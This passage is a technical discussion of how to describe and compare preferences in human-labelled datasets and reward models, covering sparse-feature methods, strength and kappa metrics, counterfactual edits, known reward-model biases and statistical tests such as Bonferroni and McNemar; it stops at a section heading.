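A feature starts out as an unnamed column of numbers. To name it, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five response pairs with high values for that feature and ask what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. GPT-5 mini then reads 300 other pairs and marks whether each description fits the first response more (+1), the second more (−1) or neither (0). The *fidelity* of a description is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values, where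 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The description with the highest fidelity becomes the name.

Movva and colleagues discard a feature if even its best description has no statistically significant correlation with it. They kept between 16 and 31 features for each of the seven datasets. The test is lenient, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs and 32 features. The average fidelity was 0.33. This is much better than the 0.13 they got from principal components, a standard way to summarise embeddings, but it still leaves most of a feature's variation unexplained.

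A feature's name can be imprecise. The LMArena feature named for refusals is active in 16% of pairs, but when Movva and colleagues had a language model look for explicit refusals, it found them in only 8.8%. At least about 45% of the pairs where the feature is active therefore contain no explicit refusal. Fidelity also doesn't measure how well a name fits pairs where the feature is zero, because the 300 test pairs exclude them. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the names as a starting point and reading examples.

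The labels come in at the last step. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

Pr(y₁ preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of equal length. Movva and colleagues also convert it into a change in win rate, the predicted chance that y₁ wins when it has more of the attribute minus the chance when y₂ has more. For refusals in LMArena the change is −31 percentage points. The refusing response therefore wins about 34.5% of the time and its rival about 65.5%, if they are equally long.

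Controlling for length can greatly change an attribute's measured effect. In PRISM, Findeis and colleagues found that annotators chose the response with a numbered list in 72% of the pairs where that principle applied. Movva and colleagues, who controlled for length, found a small effect in the opposite direction, with responses that avoid lists gaining 5 points. Lists tend to be long, and PRISM's annotators often preferred long responses, so length may explain much of the first result. The two studies also selected different pairs and worded the attribute differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

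### How much do the features capture?

Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well all of a dataset's features together predict its labels. AUC is the chance that the predictor gives y₁ a higher probability of winning in a pair that y₁ won than in a pair that y₂ won. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset and made predictions from the full embedding difference.

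| Dataset | Reward model | Full embedding difference | Sparse features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The features had an average AUC of 0.672, which is impressive for about four active features per pair. The reward models averaged 0.766. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier workshop paper on the method, reported that five to ten concepts accounted for much of what embeddings could predict.

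HH-RLHF is the exception, because its reward model learned a great deal that the features missed. About two-thirds of this loss occurred in the embedding difference, before the autoencoder reduced it to a few features. One possible reason is that the embeddings cover only the responses, and whether a response is appropriate may depend on the prompt. Adding terms that combined the prompt with the response raised the embedding score on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. The features therefore describe the preferences of HH-RLHF's annotators much less completely than those of LMArena's.

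Some annotators of Community Alignment explained their choices in their own words, and the method did not use these explanations. Movva and colleagues used a language model to check whether any of the four most active features for a pair matched the explanation. At least one did for 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. They told the model to ignore direction, so a feature about avoiding a subject would match an explanation from an annotator who enjoyed reading about it. This is good evidence that the features correspond to things annotators noticed, but not that they get the direction of a preference right.

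Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten attributes from each method per dataset. In separate regressions, 43 of their 50 attributes significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When one regression included both sets, the counts fell to 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI did better only on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, where eight of its attributes remained significant, compared with four of theirs.

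The principles from Inverse Constitutional AI were generally broader, and none captured the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. The method's last step probably contributes to this, because it ranks principles by right answers minus wrong answers, which favours principles that apply to many pairs. In the tests by Findeis and colleagues, a principle favouring overly long responses applied to 97% of LMArena's pairs and was right on 57% of those, a net gain of about 14 right answers per 100 pairs. A principle against refusals that applied to 16% of pairs and was right on 65.5% of those would gain only about 5 (16 × (0.655 − 0.345)). A developer comparing two datasets for safety would probably care more about the principle against refusals.

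### Differences across the datasets

The seven datasets in the study are LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of Reddit comments with their votes, and the mixture used to train the model Tulu 3. The table shows some of the attributes the method found. Each effect is the change in win rate, in percentage points, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Attribute | Effect | Share of pairs |
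|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | Joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 | 11% |
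| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The datasets differ most on refusals. LMArena's voters chose the refusing response about a third of the time, while in HH-RLHF the response that refused a violent or illegal request won about 57% of the time. Movva and colleagues found that in the LMArena pairs with the strongest values, voters overwhelmingly chose unsafe content over a correct refusal, and swapped the labels on these pairs to make a safer reward model.

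However, the requests may differ in kind. All four LMArena examples in the paper ask for sexual or grotesque fiction, and none asks for help with a crime. LMArena's voters and HH-RLHF's annotators could agree that a model shouldn't explain how to hurt someone and disagree only about fiction. Sorting LMArena's refusals by type of request and estimating the effect for each type would show whether the disagreement is limited to fiction.

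Movva and colleagues also contrast Reddit's informality with the more formal preferences in HH-RLHF and PRISM. The individual effects on Reddit are small, and the effect of a joke seems to depend on the wording. A joke or one-liner gains 3 points, but a curt and dismissive quip, which is a separate feature, loses 3.

Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast between PRISM and Community Alignment to how each dataset sampled its responses, since the annotators had the same instruction. But according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM's users could also choose a conversation about a controversial subject or one with no guidance, so only some of them followed the shared instruction. Controversial prompts would produce more pairs in which one model answers and the other declines, whatever the sampling method. Training the autoencoder only on PRISM's values conversations would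 help separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of sampling.

The datasets also differ in how their labels were collected. PRISM's users rate each response from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's users pick the best of four. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues predict only the choice between the top-rated and bottom-rated responses. For Reddit, they require the winning comment to have at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing comment. Restricting the data to clear wins tends to make effects larger, so an effect of 14 points in PRISM and one of 7 points in another dataset might reflect equally strong preferences.

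The sustainability result shows how much a dataset's responses can affect the preferences its annotators appear to have. Community Alignment's annotators seem to dislike environmentalism, although 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples, a user asks for outfits for a formal event or help building a website, and one response talks about renting clothes or choosing a web host that runs on renewable energy. The prompt used to sample the responses asked for diverse values, some of which had little to do with the question. A dataset in which users asked about the environment might show the opposite effect even with the same annotators.

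### Do the datasets really conflict?

Movva and colleagues conclude that datasets often encode conflicting preferences, and that mixing them could therefore give a model contradictory training. The feature lists alone can't establish this, because each dataset has its own autoencoder, which learns 32 features and may divide up the possible differences in its own way. LMArena has a feature for refusing a request and a separate one for a generic one-sentence refusal. HH-RLHF has features for engaging with illegal requests, for withholding harmful advice and for replying with apologies or refusals instead of an answer, none of which exactly matches LMArena's refusal feature. Community Alignment has no feature for refusals, probably because its responses rarely differ in that way.

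Similar names aren't enough to match features either. Reddit has one feature for long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes, with an effect of +29, and another for detailed responses of several sentences with explanations, with an effect of −10. Someone who found the first in one dataset and the second in another might well report a conflict, even though both come from the same votes on the same comments.

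Features can also differ somewhat between runs on the same dataset. Movva and colleagues reran their method on HH-RLHF with a second embedding model and matched each feature from the first run to the closest one from the second. Most matches were good. But a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action matched most closely with one for brief responses without specific details, which doesn't mention harm. Two runs with different random seeds gave similar features with slightly different boundaries. A comparison of two datasets should therefore include a baseline that shows how well features from two runs on a single dataset match.

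To get around the problem, Movva and colleagues had one language model mark the fixed list of twelve attributes described earlier in every dataset. They chose attributes general enough to apply across datasets, and left an attribute out for any dataset where it appeared in fewer than 5% of pairs. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it. Reddit's users favoured a critical stance that stresses negative consequences, but Community Alignment's annotators did not. Overall, preferences tended to split between Reddit and LMArena on one side and the other three datasets on the other.

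This is much better evidence, because the same words, applied by the same model, predict opposite choices. But it doesn't show how common such reversals are, since Movva and colleagues picked the twelve attributes partly because they looked interesting. Nor does it show that the two groups would disagree about the same pair of responses. People may enjoy a joke in a casual Reddit thread and dislike one in reply to a question about religion.

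The distinction matters for training on a mixture. Suppose the joking response wins 60% of the time on Reddit and 40% in HH-RLHF. A reward model that ignored the prompt would learn from an equal mixture that jokes make no difference. But reward models are given the prompt, and one that could distinguish Reddit threads from HH-RLHF conversations might learn both preferences. The preferences would interfere only on prompts that could have come from either dataset. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences might cancel out in a mixture, but they don't train a model on one to check. A direct test would have both groups of annotators label the same pairs.

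### Comparing people within one dataset

Groups within the same dataset can be compared on the same features, because a single autoencoder covers all of them. Many of Community Alignment's annotators labeled enough pairs for Movva and colleagues to study them individually. They gave each annotator a separate coefficient for a feature and assumed these coefficients follow a normal distribution. Its mean is the typical preference, and its standard deviation, τ, measures how much annotators differ.

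Annotators differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or lists. The mean coefficient for paragraphs was −0.37, so most annotators preferred lists, but τ was 0.42, almost twice as large as for any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A description of the whole dataset would show only a strong preference for lists, and a second dataset with more annotators who prefer paragraphs could look quite different even if no individual's preferences had changed.

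They also tested whether preferences varied with the annotators' backgrounds. The preference about lists varied with age, education and gender, and the preference about sustainability varied with country and politics. The paper reports the statistical significance of these differences but not their size or direction, so it's unclear which groups were more averse to sustainability. The annotators also wrote their own prompts, so some of the variation may come from what each group asked about.

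The same analysis would be harder for PRISM. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which studies individual users in PRISM and Community Alignment, reports that PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per user. If a search finds clear differences between people in Community Alignment and none in PRISM, PRISM's smaller samples may be the reason. Sample size probably also affects how many attributes appear to matter in each dataset. In Community Alignment, the largest of the seven datasets, 29 of 31 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 13 of 23 in PRISM.

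## What is learned by measuring several reward models or datasets against one fixed list?

Researchers can fix the list of attributes in advance so that they don't have to match attributes from separate searches. Movva and colleagues did this with twelve attributes. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 40 attributes, called traits, chosen from published research, online discussions and the output of automatic methods, including Inverse Constitutional AI and VibeCheck.

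### Relevance, kappa and strength

For every pair of responses, the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reports which response shows a trait more, or that the trait doesn't separate them. Findeis and colleagues compare its answers with the annotators' choices using three quantities:

relevance = pairs in which the verifier picks one response / all pairs

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

strength = κ × relevance

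Here κ is Cohen's kappa, p_o is the share of relevant pairs in which the annotators chose the response with more of the trait, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The verifier receives the two responses in random order, so p_e is 0.5 and κ simplifies to 2p_o − 1. κ is 1 if the annotators always chose the response with more of the trait, 0 if they did so half the time, and −1 if they never did.

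The verifier compared the responses in 10,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and found a difference in structured formatting in 7,082 of them, so the trait's relevance is 0.71. Voters chose the more structured response in about 62% of these 7,082 pairs, or about 4,390, and the other response in about 2,690. This gives κ = (0.62 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.24 and a strength of 0.24 × 0.71 = 0.17. Strength is therefore the number of choices for the trait minus the number against it, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (4,390 − 2,690) / 10,000 = 0.17.

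The usual way to calculate κ estimates p_e from how often each side picks the first or second response. This would badly distort the results on MultiPref, where 77% of the labels favour the response that happens to be stored second. The estimate would treat this imbalance as a tendency that the verifier could share, and the strength of conciseness would shrink from −0.29 to −0.06.

Strength has the same form as the difference score f × (2a − 1) that Kempf and colleagues criticised, so it also can't distinguish a rare but decisive trait from a common one that barely matters.

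### Three datasets on one scale

The table gives the strength of five traits in three datasets, with 95% confidence intervals. The MultiPref figures combine all its human annotators.

| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 (0.32 to 0.35) | 0.16 (0.14 to 0.18) | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.28) |
| More concise | −0.29 (−0.30 to −0.27) | −0.09 (−0.11 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.25 to −0.21) |
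| More structured formatting | 0.23 (0.22 to 0.25) | 0.17 (0.16 to 0.19) | 0.09 (0.08 to 0.10) |
| More polite | 0.14 (0.13 to 0.15) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.02) | 0.15 (0.13 to 0.17) |
| Refuses to answer | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.01) | −0.05 (−0.05 to −0.04) | −0.05 (−0.06 to −0.04) |

All three groups tended to choose longer responses, but the tendency was about twice as strong in MultiPref as in Chatbot Arena. The gap is 0.18, or roughly 0.15 to 0.21 allowing for sampling error in both figures. Politeness made almost no difference to Chatbot Arena's voters, while the other two groups favoured it.

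Splitting strength into its two parts changes some of these conclusions. Each cell below gives relevance, then κ.

| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.47, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.46 |
| More polite | 0.34, 0.41 | 0.42, 0.01 | 0.58, 0.26 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.05, 0.18 | 0.07, −0.75 | 0.16, −0.33 |

When two responses differed in formatting, annotators in both PRISM and MultiPref chose the more structured one about three-quarters of the time. Strength alone makes PRISM's annotators appear to care much less about formatting than MultiPref's, because PRISM has fewer pairs that differ in formatting. In the terms of Movva and colleagues, the preference is measurable less often in PRISM, but annotators express it to about the same degree when it is.

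Refusals are a more serious case. In the relevant pairs, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the refusing response about one time in eight and PRISM's annotators about one time in three, even though refusals have the same strength, −0.05, in both datasets. In MultiPref, the refusing response won about 59% of the time. A developer choosing training data for a policy that must sometimes refuse would need to know these rates.

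Findeis and colleagues have a good reason for weighting by relevance. Without the weighting, the most favoured trait in Chatbot Arena would be offensiveness, which has a κ of 0.74 but applies to only 70 of the 10,000 pairs. Strength is a sensible way to rank traits within one dataset, but a researcher comparing two datasets should report relevance and κ as well.

The relevance figures also depend on how the verifier labels pairs. In Chatbot Arena, it marked one response as more verbose in 96% of pairs but one as more concise in only 47%, although the two traits are near opposites. On 101 pairs that two of the researchers labeled, the verifier matched their combined judgement about whether conciseness was relevant only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It marked conciseness as relevant far more often in PRISM (79% of pairs), so part of the gap between −0.23 and −0.09 in the first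 table may come from the verifier.

### Different annotators, same pairs

MultiPref also allows a cleaner comparison, because all three groups of annotators labeled the same prompts and responses, so any difference between the groups must come from their choices. Each of its roughly 10,000 pairs has two labels from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4 Turbo. The human labels came from many people, who each labeled only part of the data. Findeis and colleagues split the expert and non-expert labels into two sets each.

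| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 (0.28 to 0.32) and 0.32 (0.30 to 0.34) | 0.37 (0.35 to 0.39) in both sets | 0.38 (0.36 to 0.39) |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 (0.20 to 0.24) and 0.23 (0.21 to 0.25) | 0.25 (0.24 to 0.27) and 0.26 (0.25 to 0.28) | 0.29 (0.28 to 0.31) |
| More formal language | 0.10 (0.09 to 0.12) and 0.11 (0.09 to 0.12) | 0.12 (0.10 to 0.13) and 0.13 (0.11 to 0.14) | 0.17 (0.16 to 0.18) |

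The two sets from one group differ by at most 0.02, which gives a rough idea of how much variation to expect when nothing has changed. The gap between experts and non-experts is clearly larger than this on verbosity but not on formality. GPT-4 Turbo stands out on formatting and formality but is level with the non-experts on verbosity. These are also differences of degree, with experts choosing the more verbose response in about 66% of relevant pairs and non-experts in about 69%.

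Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and GPT-4 follow simpler rules than experts do. Careless labeling by the experts would produce a similar result, because random errors move every trait's κ towards zero. If experts were judging on substance, factual correctness should matter more to them than to the other annotators, but it isn't among the five traits on which the annotators differ most.

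Strengths can be compared across datasets because they share a scale, but they don't show why annotators chose as they did. In Chatbot Arena, the responses that the verifier marks as more factually correct also tend to be longer, better formatted and more confident, so a voter who wanted any one of these qualities would appear to favour the others too. Strength also doesn't control for length, and length may explain much of the apparent preference for numbered lists in PRISM.

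### Editing responses along fifteen attributes

With a reward model, a researcher can change a response and score it again. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to do this with a fixed list of 15 attributes they chose, including helpfulness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity.

The method starts with a pair of responses that a reward model has already compared. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the related words in each response and rewrites the text around them, making the preferred response worse on that attribute or the other response better. Each pair yields 30 edited responses, one per attribute on each side. An edited response is a *counterfactual* if it reverses the model's preference when compared with the other original, and a *semifactual* if it does not. In one example, a response about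 school exams was still preferred when GPT-4o made it vague, but not when GPT-4o made it encourage cheating.

An attribute's *preference flip rate* is the share of pairs in which edits to that attribute reverse the preference. Jiang and colleagues used the same edits to calculate it for three small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Two of them, v1 and v2, have the same architecture but different training data. Only v2's training data included the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

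The flip rates reflect this difference. When GPT-4o made preferred responses from the harmlessness data worse, v2 was most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness and avoiding an answer. Its ranking of the 15 attributes correlated only weakly with v1's (Kendall's τ = 0.16) and with that of the third model, pythia (τ = 0.10). The rankings of v1 and pythia, which did not have this training, were much closer to each other (τ = 0.68). The method therefore detected a difference already known from the training data, which is better evidence that it works than a plausible description would be.

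Jiang and colleagues used only pairs on which all three models originally agreed, so a search of pairs on which the models disagreed would have missed these differences. In one pair, v1 and v2 both preferred a response that declined to reveal who owned a phone number. Five edits, including one that made the preferred response less assertive, made v1 switch to the response that tried to identify the owner. Only two edits made v2 switch, including one that made the preferred response less sensitive. The models seem to have made the same choice for different reasons, although the researchers chose this single example to illustrate the overall pattern.

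Flip rates don't depend on the units of the scores, but they do depend on how large the original lead was. Suppose an edit lowers the preferred response's score by half a standard deviation in both models. If that response led by 0.3 standard deviations in one model and 0.8 in the other, only the first model's preference flips. This could help explain why pythia appeared more sensitive to every attribute when GPT-4o improved the rejected responses in another dataset, HelpSteer2. The average standardised score change, D, doesn't depend on the original lead and can be calculated from the same edits.

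The edits can also be large. On the harmlessness data, where responses are often only a sentence or two, the average word-level edit distance was 0.65 (0 means no change). Edits that large probably change more than the intended attribute.

### Known biases in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* builds a test for each of a few suspected faults instead of covering many general attributes. It tests five reward models. Three are from Skywork and share a training recipe, but each was trained from a different base language model. A fourth, from AllenAI, has the same base as one of the Skywork models. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa.

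To test the effect of length, the researchers used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer and stay correct. They compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, then with a longer correct one of about 477. The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer more often when that answer was long. Several newer models picked it less often, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. These models had been trained on data chosen to prevent a preference for length, and the correction seems to have gone too far. A test that only checked whether each model had a length bias would have grouped together models with opposite tendencies.

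To test for overconfidence, the researchers put the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

To measure sycophancy, they added a suggested answer to the user's question and recorded how often the reward model favoured it. They used only questions that the model got right without the suggestion.

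| Reward model | Base model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | DeBERTa v3 | 63% | 60% |

The two Llama models differ by 27 percentage points on wrong suggestions, while the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models differ by 7. In this small sample, the training recipe seems to matter more than the base model. But each row covers only the questions that model answered correctly, so the rows cover different sets of questions. Subtracting them properly would require restricting the test to questions that all five models answer correctly.

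The last test measures the writing style of a particular language model, which would be hard to put in words. For each response, the researchers calculated its log-probability per byte under language model m, then subtracted the median of the same quantity under other language models. A positive result means the text is more typical of m than of the others. They did this for ten language models and 4,800 responses and correlated the results with each reward model's scores. The average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models.

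According to *One Bias After Another*, Malik and colleagues had already found a related preference in RewardBench 2. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. Reinforcement learning also worked better when the reward model and the policy shared a base model. Some of the higher reward could reflect a familiar writing style rather than better responses.

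### What a reward model inherits

The base model can also affect which values a reward model favours. In 2025, Christian, Kirk and colleagues had reward models rank every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. The same developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favoured variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens.

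Two striking words from one question could be a coincidence, so *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested the pattern with word lists that psychologists had already validated. One list has 263 words for *agency*, or pursuing individual goals ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, or forming relationships ("friends", "family"). The researchers asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

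On the positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just the words themselves. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The top ten answers from the Llama-based models still contained more communion words than agency words (an average of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models), so it would be misleading to say that the Llama-based models, considered on their own, prefer agency.

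Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the base models, including versions that had received no instruction training. They also compared the base models directly. The mathematics behind DPO implies that the log-ratio of two models' probabilities, log q − log p, acts as a reward that would turn one model into the other. On its own, this ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

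score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

A token with probability 0.1 in Gemma and 0.4 in Llama scores 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger log-ratio, 6.9, but scores practically zero. By this measure, "Freedom" was the answer that most distinguished Llama from Gemma. "Love" was second from the other extreme, after a formatting symbol.

Christian and colleagues trained reward models on small Llama and Gemma models, with the same data and settings for both, to see whether preference training removes the gap between them. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Across runs with different amounts of data, largely removing it took about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

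These experiments cover one-word answers and two kinds of value, so they don't show how much the base model affects the scores of ordinary responses. Still, a developer who changes the base model and the preference data together can't attribute a new preference to the data. A researcher who compares two datasets by training a reward model on each should start both models from the same base model, and ideally repeat the comparison with another base model.

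### Finding what nobody listed

Nobody had put "Love" and "Freedom" on a list before the 2025 study. The researchers noticed the contrast between them after scoring the whole vocabulary, then chose a word list that could measure it. A list written in advance would also be unlikely to include the triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found.

In a small test on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, Findeis and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI and VibeCheck separately on the experts' and non-experts' labels. Neither method returned any trait under the same name for both groups. VibeCheck, for example, listed "Depth of Content" for experts and "Content Depth" for non-experts. The fixed list used the same traits for both groups, so their results could be compared directly. Verbosity, for instance, had a strength of 0.23 for experts and 0.35 for non-experts. But the searches also suggested three traits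 that the fixed list lacked: level of detail, completeness and technical complexity.

A mixed procedure can combine the two:

1. Search each side for attributes, using only part of its data. For two reward models, search their disagreement set as well.
2. Pool the results in one list, merge attributes that mean the same thing, and add any standard traits of interest.
3. Have one verifier mark every attribute on held-out pairs from both sides. For reward models, have one rewriter edit the responses and let both models score the edits.
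4. Report each side's result for every attribute, along with the difference.

The third step matters even for attributes that only one search found. VibeCheck listed technical complexity for the experts and creativity for the non-experts, but the experts may not care more about technical complexity than the non-experts do. If measuring it on both sets of labels gave strengths of 0.12 and 0.11, the groups would be practically the same on this attribute, and its absence from one list would be an accident of the search. The earlier test of Inverse Constitutional AI on PRISM and LMArena came close to this procedure, but it drew its candidates from a mixed sample, where attributes specific to one dataset are easier to miss.

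Pooling can't recover an attribute that every search missed, but a researcher can check whether the pooled list is missing something. Reward models A and B, for example, disagree on 200 of 1,000 pairs. A simple classifier, trained on other disagreements, uses the pooled attributes to predict which response A scored higher in each of the 200. Guessing would get about 100 right. If the classifier gets 170, the list covers most of what separates the models. If it gets 110, either an important attribute is missing or many of the disagreements are near-ties that no attribute could predict. Repeating the test on pairs where each model scores one response clearly higher would help distinguish these two explanations.

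## How can one tell that a stated difference is real?

A language model asked how two sets of examples differ will nearly always name a difference, even if the sets are random halves of one collection. A hypothesis such as "A favours bulleted lists more than B does" may reflect chance in the sample, with both models rewarding lists equally, or the real difference may be in how they reward length. The hypothesis may also be true but explain very few of the models' disagreements.

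### Ruling out luck

Suppose that 20 of the disagreements a proposer reads involve a joke, and A chose the funnier response in 15 of them. If jokes had nothing to do with the disagreements, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 4% of the time. A search over hundreds of attributes will therefore find and report several such splits by chance. Testing the hypothesis on the same 20 pairs would give the same split, so it can't show whether the difference is real.

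The researcher should therefore set some pairs aside before the search begins and use them only for the final test, where an attribute that fit the earlier pairs by chance should predict the preference only about half the time. Splitting the data by prompt is safest, because pairs that share a prompt can share the same chance pattern. A researcher who rewords a hypothesis after seeing its result needs new pairs to test the new wording. Wang and colleagues kept two held-out sets for this reason, one for choosing attributes and one for testing the 17 they chose. Seven failed the final test, though some may have failed because the test required an effect to appear with at least two rewriters.

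Testing many hypotheses at once can produce false findings even on held-out data. A test at the usual 5% level passes one false hypothesis in 20. With 30 false hypotheses and independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 30 hypotheses needs a p-value below 0.05 / 30 = 0.0017. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%.

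A correction for multiple testing counts only the hypotheses tested on held-out data, not all those the search considered. Wang and colleagues corrected for the roughly ten attributes per topic that entered validation, although each search had tried 320. They could do this because the validation prompts were new. They say the correction may be too conservative, but they preferred missing real findings to reporting false ones.

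A common alternative to the Bonferroni correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. For 30 hypotheses, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which the p-value is below 0.05 × k / 30. Every hypothesis up to and including that position passes. This suits a first screening, where a few false leads do little harm. Bonferroni is the better choice for a short list that will decide whether to release a reward model.

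### Scoring the same pairs

Suppose the 1,000 pairs on which A and B agree 80% of the time are held-out data for 30 hypotheses, one of which is about lists. In 500 of the pairs, exactly one response has a bulleted list. A picks the response with the list in 310 of these pairs (62%), and B picks it in 270 (54%).

The simplest test treats these as two independent samples of 500. The standard error of the difference is

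√(0.58 × 0.42 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.031

where 0.58 is the overall share of choices for the list. The difference of 0.08 is about 2.6 standard errors, so z = 2.6 and p is about 0.010. That would pass as a single test, but it fails the corrected threshold of 0.0017.

This test ignores the fact that A and B judged the same pairs. The table shows their choices together.

| | B picks the list | B picks the other response | Total |
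|---|---|---|---|
| A picks the list | 255 | 55 | 310 |
| A picks the other response | 15 | 175 | 190 |
| Total | 270 | 230 | 500 |

The models made the same choice on 430 pairs, which carry no information about which of them favours lists more. On the other 70, A picked the list 55 times and B picked it 15 times. If neither favoured lists more than the other, these 70 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from doing so:

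z = (55 − 15) / √(55 + 15) = 40 / 8.37 = 4.8

The p-value is about 2 in a million, which easily passes the correction.

The two tests give such different results because the first assumes that A's and B's choices are unrelated. Unrelated models with these totals would make opposite choices on about 245 of the 500 pairs. A net difference of 40 is surprising among 70 opposite choices but not very surprising among 245.

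Both models should therefore score the same pairs whenever possible. If A had judged one set of list pairs and B another, reaching a z of 4.8 would have required about 1,740 pairs for each model instead of 500 shared ones. Sharing pairs is easy with reward models, which can score any pair. It is harder with human annotators, and datasets like MultiPref, in which several groups labeled the same responses, are rare.

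Because scoring takes little compute, researchers can also easily find differences too small to matter. If two models made opposite choices on 7,000 of 50,000 list pairs, a split of 3,650 to 3,350 would pass the correction for 30 hypotheses, even though the models' rates of choosing the list would differ by only 0.6 percentage points. A researcher should report the size of the difference with its margin of error. In the earlier example, the difference is 8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 11.

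### Significant for one model but not for the other

Researchers who describe each model separately often test each one separately too. In the example, A's 310 choices out of 500 are significantly more than half (z = 5.4). B's 270 could be chance (z = 1.8) or a weaker preference for lists, so the separate tests don't establish that the models differ because A favours lists and B doesn't.

The conclusion about the difference happens to be right here, but the reasoning is wrong. Suppose that in each of another 200 pairs, exactly one response hedges with a phrase such as "I'm not certain". A picks the hedged response in 116 pairs (z = 2.3, p = 0.02) and B in 112 (z = 1.7, p = 0.09). The attribute is again significant at the 5% level for A and not for B, but their counts differ by only four pairs. If A alone picked the hedged response in 22 pairs and B alone in 18, McNemar's test gives z = 0.6,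 which is no evidence of a difference.

The same mistake can also hide a real difference. If A picked the list in 400 of 500 pairs and B in 300, both preferences would be highly significant. Checking only whether each preference is significant would suggest that the models agree about lists, even though their rates differ by 20 percentage points.

A model's preference for an attribute is the difference between how often it chooses the attribute and how often it rejects it. A claim that two models differ needs its own test of the difference between their preferences. Inferring a difference from separate tests of each model is riskiest when one model has much more data, because smaller preferences then become significant for that model only.

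### Is it lists or length?

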